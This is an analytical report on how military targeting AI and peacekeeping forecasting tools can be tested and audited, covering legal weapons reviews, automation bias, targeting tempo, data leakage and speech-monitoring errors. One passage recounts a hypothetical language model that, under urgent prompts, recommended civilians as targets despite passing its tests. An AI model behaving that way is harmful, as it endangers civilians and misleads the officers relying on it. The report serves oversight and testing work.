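UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so they do not require any army to keep a log. Resolution 79/239 (December 2024) affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. This gives states a reason to keep records from the design stage onwards, but does not specify what to record. The resolution led to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), in which the Secretary-General summarised states' submissions without prejudice to their individual positions.

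Resolution 80/58 followed in December 2025, passing by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among those against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), its practical step was to convene informal exchanges for states to discuss the report, proposals for norms and next steps. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the resulting meeting in Geneva in June 2026 as the first of its kind under UN auspices. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch urged states to require traceability in all military AI systems, but this remains a campaign demand.

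South Korea and the Netherlands have since introduced a third resolution. The Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports its adoption. Like the first two, this resolution cannot by itself create a binding duty to keep records.

### Does paperwork replace testing?

Critics of documentation rules can argue that forms crowd out tests. A manager can complete a model card in an afternoon, while 30 more flights over new terrain take weeks and may produce poor results. Senior officials can also count completed forms more easily than they can judge a test. The UK ministry's cover note lends some support to this concern because it says compliance with policy is about how a system does something, not what it does. A project team could read that as a reason to focus on process and neglect results, although the directive itself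 puts great weight on testing.

Reviewers may also disagree about what a file proves. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with stakeholders in a German research project, identifies the lack of objective criteria for accepting an assurance case as a problem. Without such criteria, auditors may reach different conclusions from the same case, so a project's approval may depend partly on who reviews it.

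A test without records cannot be checked. Outsiders can do little with the published accuracy figures for Maven and for the Air Force's experimental recogniser, because the figures came without basic details of the trials. Both systems had been tested, and a page of records would have made the results far more useful. An investigation after an incident depends on records even more, because nobody can restage the incident.

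How much the file proves depends largely on what the auditor does with it. Reading it provides weaker evidence than using it to repeat part of the test. Suppose a tester invented the results for 10 per cent of the 1,000 clips. An auditor who picks 50 clips at random and reruns build 12 on them has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of missing every invented result, assuming that a rerun exposes each one. If the tester invented only 2 per cent, that chance rises to about 36 per cent, so a suspicious auditor should rerun the whole set, which takes the computer a few hours. The rerun is possible only because someone kept the clips, the model and the settings. It does not show whether 1,000 daylight clips from a desert were the right ones to test.

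## Can an audit show that people will use the system lawfully and with judgement?

Whether an attack is lawful depends partly on what people decide to do with a system's output. Before a system enters service, lawyers can review it against the law of armed conflict, and testers can observe how representative users work with it.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a state that buys a finished drone must review it even if the seller's government already has. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Kwik (2025),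 in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, finds growing agreement that customary law also obliges states to ensure that they can use their weapons lawfully. He adds that few states carry out weapons reviews and fewer explain how they do so.

Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether attackers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Many lawyers assess only the weapon's normal expected use, not every possible misuse. Reviewers may attach conditions, which commanders can include in their rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force).

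Suppose a manufacturer puts the vehicle-labelling build in a drone that attacks whatever the build labels "military". The reviewing lawyer needs to know that the build mislabelled 30 of 100 civilian vehicles, how large the blast is, and how large an area the drone searches and for how long. The lawyer also needs evidence that an operator can stop the drone. Human Rights Watch argues that legal reviews lack adequate information when systems are adopted faster than they can be tested.

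A favourable review means that troops can use the weapon lawfully under the stated conditions, not that they will. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Assaad and Dorsey consider Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israeli forces reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza. They think both could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the problem lay more in how the forces used them.

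### Why decision-support software may escape review

Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". One can argue that it is not, because it fires nothing and armies do not review maps as weapons either. But if officers strike hundreds of targets from a computer's list, an error in the list can do as much harm as an error in a missile's guidance. Kwik acknowledges the dispute but assumes that reviews should cover such software.

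The purpose of software can also change after a review. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven's video-analysis tool, which operators adapted for targeting. A legal review of the original use would not have covered targeting.

How closely a system is reviewed can depend on whether it is classed as a weapon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, while equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, avoids extensive review. Yet a sensor that wrongly identifies an aircraft as an enemy drone can lead a gunner to shoot it down. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target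 to striking it, as a weapon system, which would presumably bring targeting software under the weapons rules.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

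The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The screens and controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient confidence", so officials have to decide how much is enough.

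Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships under an operator's supervision. A system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the second exemption, though it would still need testing. Officials have to review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those its approval covers.

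The directive applies only to weapons, so it seems to exclude a language model that just recommends targets. Outsiders also have few ways to check how officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and required annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new version appears to be public as of October 2026. The memorandum requires testing of national-security AI, but its section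 on accountability covers free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not targeting. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the 2023 directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive leaves that guidance to the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

### What error rates can show about lawful attacks

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objects but not civilians. Testers can measure part of this by counting how often a system labels civilian vehicles as military and comparing the result with analysts' errors on the same images. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so somebody still has to judge whether the measured rate is low enough for the intended use.

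An image may not show some of the facts that determine a person's legal status. A fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is protected from attack, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while taking part. Testers can stage a surrender with raised hands, but not every way a frightened person might try to give up.

Proportionality is much harder to test. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a truck carrying ammunition is parked beside a market. At three in the morning the street is empty, and at noon 40 people are shopping there. The detector may give the truck the same score both times. The expected deaths at noon are more likely to be excessive if the ammunition will sit in a depot for months than if it is about to reach a unit attacking a town.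 Testers cannot label such cases the way they label trucks, because well-informed commanders and lawyers may disagree about the answer.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target again, choosing a smaller bomb or waiting until a nearby market closes. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including whether a second drone is available. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use time pressure to excuse poor precautions if its own choice of an AI-enabled method created that pressure.

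An auditor can test the factual estimates that feed into these judgements. If software estimates how many people are near the truck, testers can check its estimates against crowds of known size. They can also run an exercise that leaves the market out of the first report and see whether officers ask what is next to the truck. But weighing lives against military advantage remains a human decision. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

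### When reviewers accept the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Suppose a system mislabels 10 per cent of the objects it examines, and reviewers check every label. If they miss 10 per cent of the errors, 1 per cent of all labels are errors that pass review. If automation bias makes them miss 70 per cent, that share rises to 7 per cent of all labels, even though the system's test score is the same in both cases.

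A more accurate machine can produce a worse result if reviewers trust it too much. Suppose developers cut its error rate from 10 per cent to 5, but reviewers come to trust it so much that they accept 70 per cent of its errors instead of 10. Uncaught errors then rise from 1 per cent of its outputs to 3.5 per cent.

Reviewers can also reject correct labels. If they overrule 5 per cent of the 90 per cent that are right, they add mistakes in another 4.5 per cent of cases. Rejecting a correct "military" label may cause the unit to miss a target, while accepting a false one may lead it to attack civilians. A tester should therefore report wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted labels separately.

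Experiments suggest that an acceptance rate near 70 per cent is possible. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with the help of a computer that flagged events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people working without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments available to them contradicted it. Trained aircrew might do better than students, or they might do worse because they have more to distract them.

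In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to targeting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course might therefore make officers too trusting, but the study compared different people, so it cannot show how training changes any one of them. The participants were members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about soldiers.

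### A trial with representative users

A military can measure automation bias in its own analysts:

1. Testers collect clips whose contents they know, including 100 that the machine labels wrongly.
2. They divide the analysts into two groups. One labels half of the clips unaided and the other half with the machine's label on screen, and the other group does the reverse.
3. For the 100 clips that the machine got wrong, they compare how often analysts chose the wrong label with and without its help.

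Suppose analysts mislabel 25 per cent of those clips when working alone and 70 per cent when they can see the machine's answer. Seeing the answer has added 45 percentage points to their error rate. If they had mislabelled 65 per cent when working alone, most of the errors would come from the difficulty of the clips, and a warning about automation bias would do little good. Without the unaided group, the testers could not tell which explanation was right.

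If 40 analysts each judge 100 clips, their 4,000 answers are not independent, because some analysts are more trusting than others and some clips mislead nearly everyone. Testers have to allow for this grouping when they calculate the margin of error, as they must with video frames from one flight.

The analysts should work a normal shift with their usual interruptions. Testers can also allow 90 seconds per clip in some sessions and ten minutes in others. If analysts catch most errors in ten minutes but few in 90 seconds, the approving authority can limit how many cases each analyst handles per hour. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of AI use within what its users can mentally handle, and a trial like this could help estimate how many cases per hour that is.

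Even a well-run trial may understate the problem, because people tend to be more careful when they know testers are watching. Rare errors are particularly hard to study. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs, an analyst who reviews 200 per shift will see an error about once every five shifts. A trial that shows the same analyst ten errors in an afternoon will keep them much more alert.

Kwik describes a hypothetical language model that helps officers analyse targets. Under pressure, the officers write urgent prompts, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. It wrongly recommends civilians as targets, and the officers approve many of these recommendations. The model had passed its tests. Kwik notes that a high-stress simulation might have revealed the behaviour, but that testers might not have written the same prompts as officers in a real operation.

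### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

US Central Command reportedly used Claude through Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to Pentagon figures cited by War on the Rocks, the campaign against Iran reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These averages do not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many people can work at once.

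If a different reviewer checks each target, the average time available is 86 seconds multiplied by the number of reviewers on duty.

| Reviewers on duty throughout the day | Average time per target, one reviewer each | Average time per target, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 48 minutes |

The number of people who reviewed the targets does not appear to be public. It is also unclear how many targets planners had studied before the campaign began, or how evenly the work was spread over the day. The overall tempo therefore does not show whether the reviews were hasty or careful. Human Rights Watch notes that some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths, but the tempo alone cannot show whether they are right.

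An auditor can use the same arithmetic before deployment. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If one person spends ten minutes on each, the force needs 167 reviewers on duty at all times. A staffing plan with 20 reviewers would allow each 72 seconds per decision. The auditor could compare that figure with the results of the user trial.

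*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, includes the Pentagon's statement that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That statement does not show how many of the machine's errors the reviewers catch. The article also describes targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisages future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A trial in which analysts approve each target would provide little evidence of how well people would do this monitoring, because they would have to notice an error and intervene in time.

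### Repeating the legal assessment

Kwik argues for legal reviews that continue throughout a system's life. He imagines drones that misidentify civilians as targets when a regional clothing pattern appears at a particular angle. Testers had included typical local clothing but not that combination of pattern and angle. People's knowledge of the system has changed, but the software and the region have not, so most rules that call for a new review after a modification would not apply.

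Under his proposal, reviewers would treat every approval as provisional, collect information from the field without waiting for complaints, and revise restrictions quickly. In the drone example, they might forbid using the drone where people wear the pattern.

This depends on units sharing their reports. Suppose ten platoons use the drones, and each normally averages one mistaken identification every five months. In one month, every platoon has one. A single platoon would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one error in an ordinary month, so its commander could reasonably blame bad luck. But headquarters would see ten errors where it expected two, which would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 months if the errors were independent.

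Headquarters can make that comparison only if somebody finds out whom the drones hit. Kwik cites research showing that US assessments after attacks often lack data, and that most focus on whether the attack achieved its military purpose. He recommends tracking civilian harm as a core part of these assessments. The logs described earlier would help investigators link each case to what the system detected, but investigators could not use them to identify the dead.

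Kwik presents continuing review as good practice rather than an established legal duty, since the wording of Article 36 covers a weapon only up to its adoption. Continuing review would also be expensive for smaller armed forces. A formal review may take longer than a month-long operation, so he wants commanders to monitor results and restrict a system themselves in the meantime.

### Should commanders carry the burden instead?

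Some would leave lawful use to commanders' training and the rules of engagement and confine the audit to technical performance. There is a good case for this, because the law places duties on the people who plan and order attacks and, unlike the auditor, they know about the market beside the truck. Assaad and Dorsey insist that commanders cannot transfer their responsibility to technology. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise or operate a weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever approval the weapon has.

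But training does not help an officer notice an error that the screen does not show. In Kwik's example of the language model, the officers had no reason to suspect that urgent wording would change its recommendations. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that users who cannot see that an output is unreliable end up applying the law to an account of events that may be false.

Rules of engagement also need evidence from tests. Suppose a commander responds to the 7 per cent error rate by requiring a second reviewer. If the reviewers judge independently and each accepts 70 per cent of the machine's errors, both will accept 49 per cent of them, and 4.9 per cent of all labels will still be wrong after review. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the target, the figure will probably be closer to 7 per cent. Requiring reviewers to consult a separate source before they see the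 machine's label might work better. Testers can compare the two rules in the same user trial before the commander chooses one.

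## What can be checked before a peacekeeping mission uses an AI tool?

Peacekeeping missions use data tools mainly to learn where civilians are in danger, so that a patrol can arrive before the attackers. These tools do not fire weapons, and some contain no AI. An auditor must therefore first find out what a tool does and whether any part of it uses machine learning.

### Which mission tools contain machine learning?

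By 2023 almost every peacekeeping mission used SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise), a database where staff log attacks, troop movements, protests and abductions. *New Technologies and the Protection of Civilians in UN Peace Operations* (Sarfati, 2023) describes how several missions connected it to a Microsoft program that draws charts and maps. The mission in Mali used the charts to check whether violence against civilians was linked to troop rotations, and found no correlation. Unite Aware, a newer platform, combines SAGE with a mission's other datasets in one interface. Neither tool needs machine learning to store records or draw maps, so an auditor would mostly check the data.

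Radio monitoring depends on machine learning. UN Global Pulse's *Radio mining monitoring local radio conversations can help build peace* reports that the UN used automatic speech recognition and language processing to follow public stations in Mali. Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025) describes the Unite Wave platform, which transcribes, translates and analyses broadcasts for missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon.

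Machine-learning forecasts of violence are still mostly academic work. Duursma and Karlsrud report in *Predict and prevent* that most early warning in missions is qualitative analysis by a group of experts. Sarfati found in 2023 that the UN's existing data could support analysis of past events and general trends, but not prediction.

| Tool | Does it contain machine learning? | What an auditor can test |
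|---|---|---|
| SAGE and Unite Aware | Not needed to store or map incidents | Whether entries are accurate, complete and free of duplicates |
| Conflict forecasts | Usually | Whether they predict later violence better than a simple rule |
| Drone and satellite images | Only if software, not an analyst, finds the objects | Recall and false alarms for each sensor and terrain |
| Radio and social-media monitoring | Yes, for speech recognition and automatic translation; a plain keyword search needs none | Errors in each language and at each step |

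An auditor learns little from the label "AI". Challenges Forum lists the mapping of flood displacement in South Sudan as a recent example of AI in missions. *Why Peacekeeping needs digital transformation*, by UN officials McCarthy and Kouloubandi, describes the South Sudan mission's flood dashboard as a database with a baseline and a tracking system, and does not mention machine learning. The two accounts may concern different tools, and an auditor would have to ask whether they do.

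### How to audit a forecast of local violence

Suppose a mission is considering a program that names, each month, the 20 villages out of 500 that are most likely to suffer an attack. An auditor could test it on past records:

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as the end of 2023, and give the developer only the records that the mission held on that date.
2. Have the developer train the program on those records and forecast every month of 2024.
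3. Compare the forecasts with the attacks that took place.
4. Move the cut-off forward by a year and repeat.
5. Score a simple rule on the same months.

The cut-off has to apply to the date when staff entered a record, not just the date of the attack, because some records are entered late. *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026), a report by the UN's internal auditors, found that over half of the human rights cases documented by the mission in South Sudan did not reach the UN human rights office's database on time. A test that uses the completed database gives the program information that no forecaster had at the time.

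The further ahead a program forecasts, the older its training examples have to be. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026) used data up to October 2017 to forecast December 2018, 14 months ahead. Their latest usable training example started in August 2016 and ended in October 2017, the last month for which they knew the outcome.

The simplest rule to compare the program with is one that predicts attacks on the same villages as last month. Suppose attackers strike 20 villages every month, and 12 of them were also struck the month before. The rule will be right about 12 of the 20 villages it warns about. If the program is right about 13 out of 20, its precision is 65 per cent, but that is only one village more than the rule, which needs no software.

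The total also doesn't show how many correct predictions were for villages that had been quiet, which matters most to the mission. One program might correctly name all 12 villages with repeat attacks and one that had been quiet. Another might correctly name eight with repeat attacks and five that had been quiet. Both are right 13 times, but the mission probably already patrols the places attacked last month, so the second program adds much more. The auditor should report repeat and new attacks separately.

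New attacks are hard to forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues write that past violence is often the only detailed and frequently updated information available, and that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will break out. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (von der Maase, 2025) describes a neural network trained only on past violence and reports that it matches or beats the best earlier systems. Such a model may forecast well for a region at war but have little information to use in a district that has been quiet for years.

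### Leakage of test information

Leakage happens when information about the test answers reaches a model while its developers are building it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, looked for it in research on predicting civil war. Of the 124 papers they found, 12 predicted civil war, tested their predictions on separate data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models performed much better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

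When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case in which civil war broke out than to a random one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

Three of the errors came from the way researchers had filled gaps in the data. Software typically fills a gap with a value that fits the rest of the record. If the record includes whether war broke out, the filled-in value can carry that information into the model's inputs. The fourth paper used stand-ins for civil war as inputs. A mission could make the same mistake by using a monthly count of displaced people to predict attacks in the same month, because many of those people would have fled after the attacks.

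Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data to find these errors, since none was visible in the text of the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a form in which they defend three claims: that the test data stayed separate from the training data throughout, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the cases the model is meant for. An auditor could ask a vendor for the same form. A vendor can fill it in wrongly, though, so the auditor should also run the code.

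Test results are also imprecise when the test data contain few events. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one study the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent interval from 0.66 to 0.95 and found no significant advantage over the study's four baseline models. A single mission may record only a few large attacks in a year, so its own test could easily be just as imprecise.

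### Forecasts made before the events

Researchers can rule out much of the leakage by publishing forecasts before the events. The political scientist Håvard Hegre and colleagues have compared nine years of published civil-war forecasts with what happened. Those forecasts covered whole countries by year, which is too coarse for a mission that has to choose between villages.

VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System), a research project that forecasts conflict, ran a prediction challenge in 2023/24 at a finer scale. It asked teams to predict monthly deaths in each of 13,110 squares of land across Africa and the Middle East. The teams submitted forecasts for test years from 2018 to 2023, and then for July 2024 to June 2025, which had not yet happened.

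Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the squares, or about 52 at most, had any deaths in an average month of the training data. A forecast of no deaths anywhere would therefore be right for more than 99.6 per cent of them. Mittermaier and colleagues, who entered the contest, beat benchmarks built from past violence on almost every comparison, but the scores differed very little. They concluded from a simulation that such small differences probably reflected a sizeable difference in quality. Their models did clearly better than the benchmarks in countries and years with some violence, and relatively worse in countries with none. A mission would want an outsider to confirm these findings, because the entrants were assessing their own models.

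The contest required each team to give probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, not a single number. An auditor can check whether such probabilities are right on average. If a program gives each of 300 villages a 10 per cent chance of an attack, attackers should strike about 30. If they strike 60, the program understates the danger, even if it ranks the villages in the right order.

A mission could not use these forecasts directly to decide where to send patrols, because each square is about 55 kilometres across at the equator. The contest also counted only deaths in fighting that involved a government. It left out battles between militias and massacres of civilians, which are often what a mission with a mandate to protect civilians most needs to foresee. Von der Maase's model covers all three kinds of violence.

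### Incidents that nobody records

All these tests compare a forecast with recorded violence. Staff and reporters record an attack only if they hear about it, and they are more likely to hear about one that happens near a base, a road or a phone mast. Duursma and Karlsrud cite a comparison of UN and media data from Darfur suggesting that the UN's records were less complete where it had no peacekeepers. Relying on phones adds another bias, because young, urban and relatively wealthy people use them more. News reports have a similar weakness. Mittermaier and colleagues consider the details of recorded attacks reasonably accurate but say it is often hard to know what share of the violence goes unreported.

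Suppose two valleys each suffer 20 attacks a year. One has a base and good phone coverage, and staff record 18 of its attacks. In the other, they record six. A model trained on these records will rate the first valley three times as dangerous. Testing the model on a later year's records will seem to confirm this, because those records have the same gap. If the mission then moves patrols from the second valley to the first, it will receive even fewer reports from the second, and the model will rate that valley safer still.

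Inconsistent records add to the problem. Sarfati found that missions often had no standard definitions for civilians, incident types or perpetrator types, and that the UN had no organisation-wide system for validating the data. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo logged hundreds of incidents a day and had one officer to manage them, which at 300 a day would allow 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift.

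An auditor can estimate how many attacks are missing from the records by checking how much two lists overlap. If UN staff recorded 60 attacks and local journalists recorded 40, with 24 on both lists, the estimated total is 100, of which 76 are on at least one list. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to miss attacks in the same remote villages.

Surveys of residents can reach those villages. Robert Blair, Christopher Blattman and Alexandra Hartman used surveys to forecast violence in Liberian communities. They trained models to predict violence in 2010 from conditions in 2008, then forecast violence in 2012 before collecting that year's data. Given one community that turned violent and one that did not, the models would pick the violent one about seven times in ten (the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.74, depending on how they defined violence). That is accurate enough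 to help rank communities for extra attention, but a mission that treated each warning as a prediction would often be wrong. Surveys are also slow, and residents may not tell a stranger about an attack by people who still live nearby.

### When a warning prevents the attack

When a mission prevents an attack it was warned about, the warning can look like a mistake. Suppose a program warns about 100 villages, and attackers would strike 50 of them if the mission did nothing, so the program's precision is 50 per cent. The mission sends a patrol to every village, and the patrols deter 30 of the 50 attacks. The records now show 20 attacks after 100 warnings, so the patrols' success has lowered the program's measured precision to 20 per cent.

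Retraining on these records makes the problem worse. The new data show 30 villages where armed men gathered and no attack followed, so the next version may learn that such gatherings are harmless. The feedback also distorts the comparison with the simple rule. If the mission already patrols the villages attacked last month, it prevents some repeat attacks, and the rule looks less accurate than it is.

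Before deployment, a mission can run a silent trial, in which the program produces forecasts for a few months but the people who plan patrols do not see them. An office outside the mission keeps the dated forecasts and later compares them with events. Planners continue to use their existing warnings, so nobody loses existing protection. But the trial could reveal that the program had correctly flagged a village where people died. A mission can reduce that risk by testing on past records first and keeping the silent trial short.

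If a mission has more warnings than patrols, it can assign the patrols by lot to learn how accurate the warnings are and how many attacks patrols prevent. Suppose 100 villages have about the same forecast risk, and the mission draws lots to decide which 50 get a patrol. Attackers strike 25 of the 50 villages without a patrol and ten of the 50 with one. The first figure puts the program's precision at about 50 per cent, and the difference between the two suggests that patrols prevented about three in every five attacks. With numbers this small, the 30-point difference in attack rates has a margin of error of about 18 points. The difference will also exaggerate the benefit of patrols if attackers simply moved from patrolled villages to the others. Drawing lots is hard to defend if staff have any good reason to think one village is in greater danger.

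At a minimum, the mission should log every warning, along with what it did in response and when. Duursma and Karlsrud cite an inspection which found that missions took 2.8 days on average to react to attacks on civilians. If patrols respond to warnings that slowly, they will prevent few attacks. The program's score will then be distorted very little, but the warnings will also be of little use.

### Speech tools and local languages

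A tool that monitors radio for hate speech works in steps, and errors accumulate. Suppose it transcribes 80 per cent of the dangerous passages correctly, translates 90 per cent of those correctly, and flags 75 per cent of the correct translations. It then finds 54 per cent of the dangerous passages. If it transcribes only 40 per cent correctly in a smaller language, it finds 27 per cent, although the last step would still score 75 per cent if tested alone.

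The auditor therefore needs a separate test for each language. Good results on radio in Mali would be weak evidence that a tool works for Sango in the Central African Republic or Arabic in Lebanon. Test data are expensive because people have to transcribe them by hand. KPBS (2016) reported that developers at a UN laboratory in Kampala needed hours of carefully transcribed audio in each language to build an early radio tool. Stellenbosch University's *Automatic speech recognition for humanitarian applications in Somali* shows that such tools can be built for languages with few digital resources. The auditor then needs more audio, from stations and speakers that the developer did not use.

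Someone also has to decide which passages are dangerous. A priest who quotes a slogan to condemn it uses the same words as a militia leader who means it. Few peacekeepers speak the host country's local languages, The Linguist reported in 2022, so they can rarely judge this themselves. A better test would have native speakers from different communities label each passage separately. The auditor should report any disagreements, since a single "correct" label would hide them.

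None of the social media monitoring tools Sarfati lists can monitor WhatsApp, which carries much of the false information in many countries. She also notes that the tools do not locate a threat precisely enough for a tactical response, and that missions mostly use them to analyse events afterwards. An audit should therefore measure whether the tool identifies the right district in time to act, as well as whether it labels posts correctly.

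### What UN rules require before use

The UN has general principles on AI but few specific rules for missions. In 2022 the heads of UN organisations endorsed ethical principles for AI, including defined purpose, proportionate use and human oversight. In 2024 the Secretary-General issued guidance on human rights due diligence, under which UN bodies should identify and reduce the risks that their use of digital technology poses to people's rights. *Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Peacekeeping Operations*, published in May 2025 by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, still found no unified, binding UN policy on AI in peacekeeping.

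The UN Department of Peace Operations, which runs the missions, has since adopted a mandatory procedure, *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), which took effect on 1 June 2026 and covers only synthetic images, video and sound. A trainer who wants to make a realistic virtual-reality exercise with AI must get permission from the head of the department or mission and document the risks, the need for synthetic material, the safeguards and the remedies. The procedure explicitly excludes AI for analysis and data processing, so it does not apply to a program that forecasts attacks on villages.

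Other documents give general guidance. The United Nations' *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* (2025) covers generative AI for everyday tasks such as summarising meetings. The UN Innovation Network's *Framework for a Model Policy on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* gives UN bodies a common reference for writing their own policies.

It is unclear whether any of these rules requires an independent technical test before a mission uses an analytical tool. A human rights assessment cannot replace such a test, because a team could write that a radio-monitoring tool may mistake a priest for an agitator, appoint someone to review its output, and complete the form without measuring how often this happens. Challenges Forum says impact assessments, due diligence and accountability mechanisms for such technology "remain nascent".

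Internal oversight does not yet fill this gap. OIOS completed 56 audits and 10 evaluations of peace operations in 2025, on subjects that included humanitarian access, recruitment and vehicle spare parts. OIOS's *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026) covered 1,217 digital initiatives and found that most lacked structured performance indicators and relied on basic usage figures. Usage figures, such as how many people open a dashboard, do not measure whether its warnings are right. The evaluation excluded peacekeeping missions because OIOS planned to begin a separate evaluation of them in 2026.

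### Consent, vulnerable people and borrowed equipment

A mission normally needs the host government's consent to fly drones. Sarfati writes that governments have mostly given it, but some have tried to impose conditions, citing sovereignty and the confidentiality of what the UN collects. Such conditions can affect audits as well as operations. If a government bans flights near its army's positions, testers cannot collect images there, and the resulting map may show no incidents in places where soldiers are abusing civilians. The operating envelope should list the banned areas so that people using the map know it lacks data there.

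Incident records can endanger the people in them. Sarfati advises missions to record victims' sex, age and community after an attack. In a small village, those details may identify a survivor of sexual violence even without her name. An auditor can count how many residents fit each combination of details and ask staff to remove or broaden details when only a few people fit. This may make the forecast less accurate. The auditor can avoid spreading the records further by running the test on the mission's own computers and taking away only the scores.

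The forecasts need protection too. An armed group that obtained the list of 20 villages would learn where the next patrols were likely to go. Duursma and Karlsrud also warn that attackers could alter a mission's data to mislead it about events. The auditor can test whether staff would notice by having an authorised person change some entries in a copy of the database.

Much of a mission's surveillance equipment comes with its troops, and its quality depends on the country that sends them. A vehicle detector that passed its test on one battalion's drone video may fail when the next battalion brings a different camera. The mission can run a short trial with known vehicles whenever a new contingent arrives. Sarfati reports that frequent rotation made it a burden to train users of one early-warning app, so the trial should include both the new users and the new camera.

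### How this compares with military testing

A mistaken forecast may send a patrol to a quiet village, which wastes fuel and leaves another village without protection. This is less direct than launching a missile by mistake, but the harm can still be serious, and it falls on people who had no say in the choice of tool. Challenges Forum warns that host populations could become testing grounds for new technology, and that tools sold to missions for better "targeting" in the protection of civilians may have helped others commit atrocities elsewhere.

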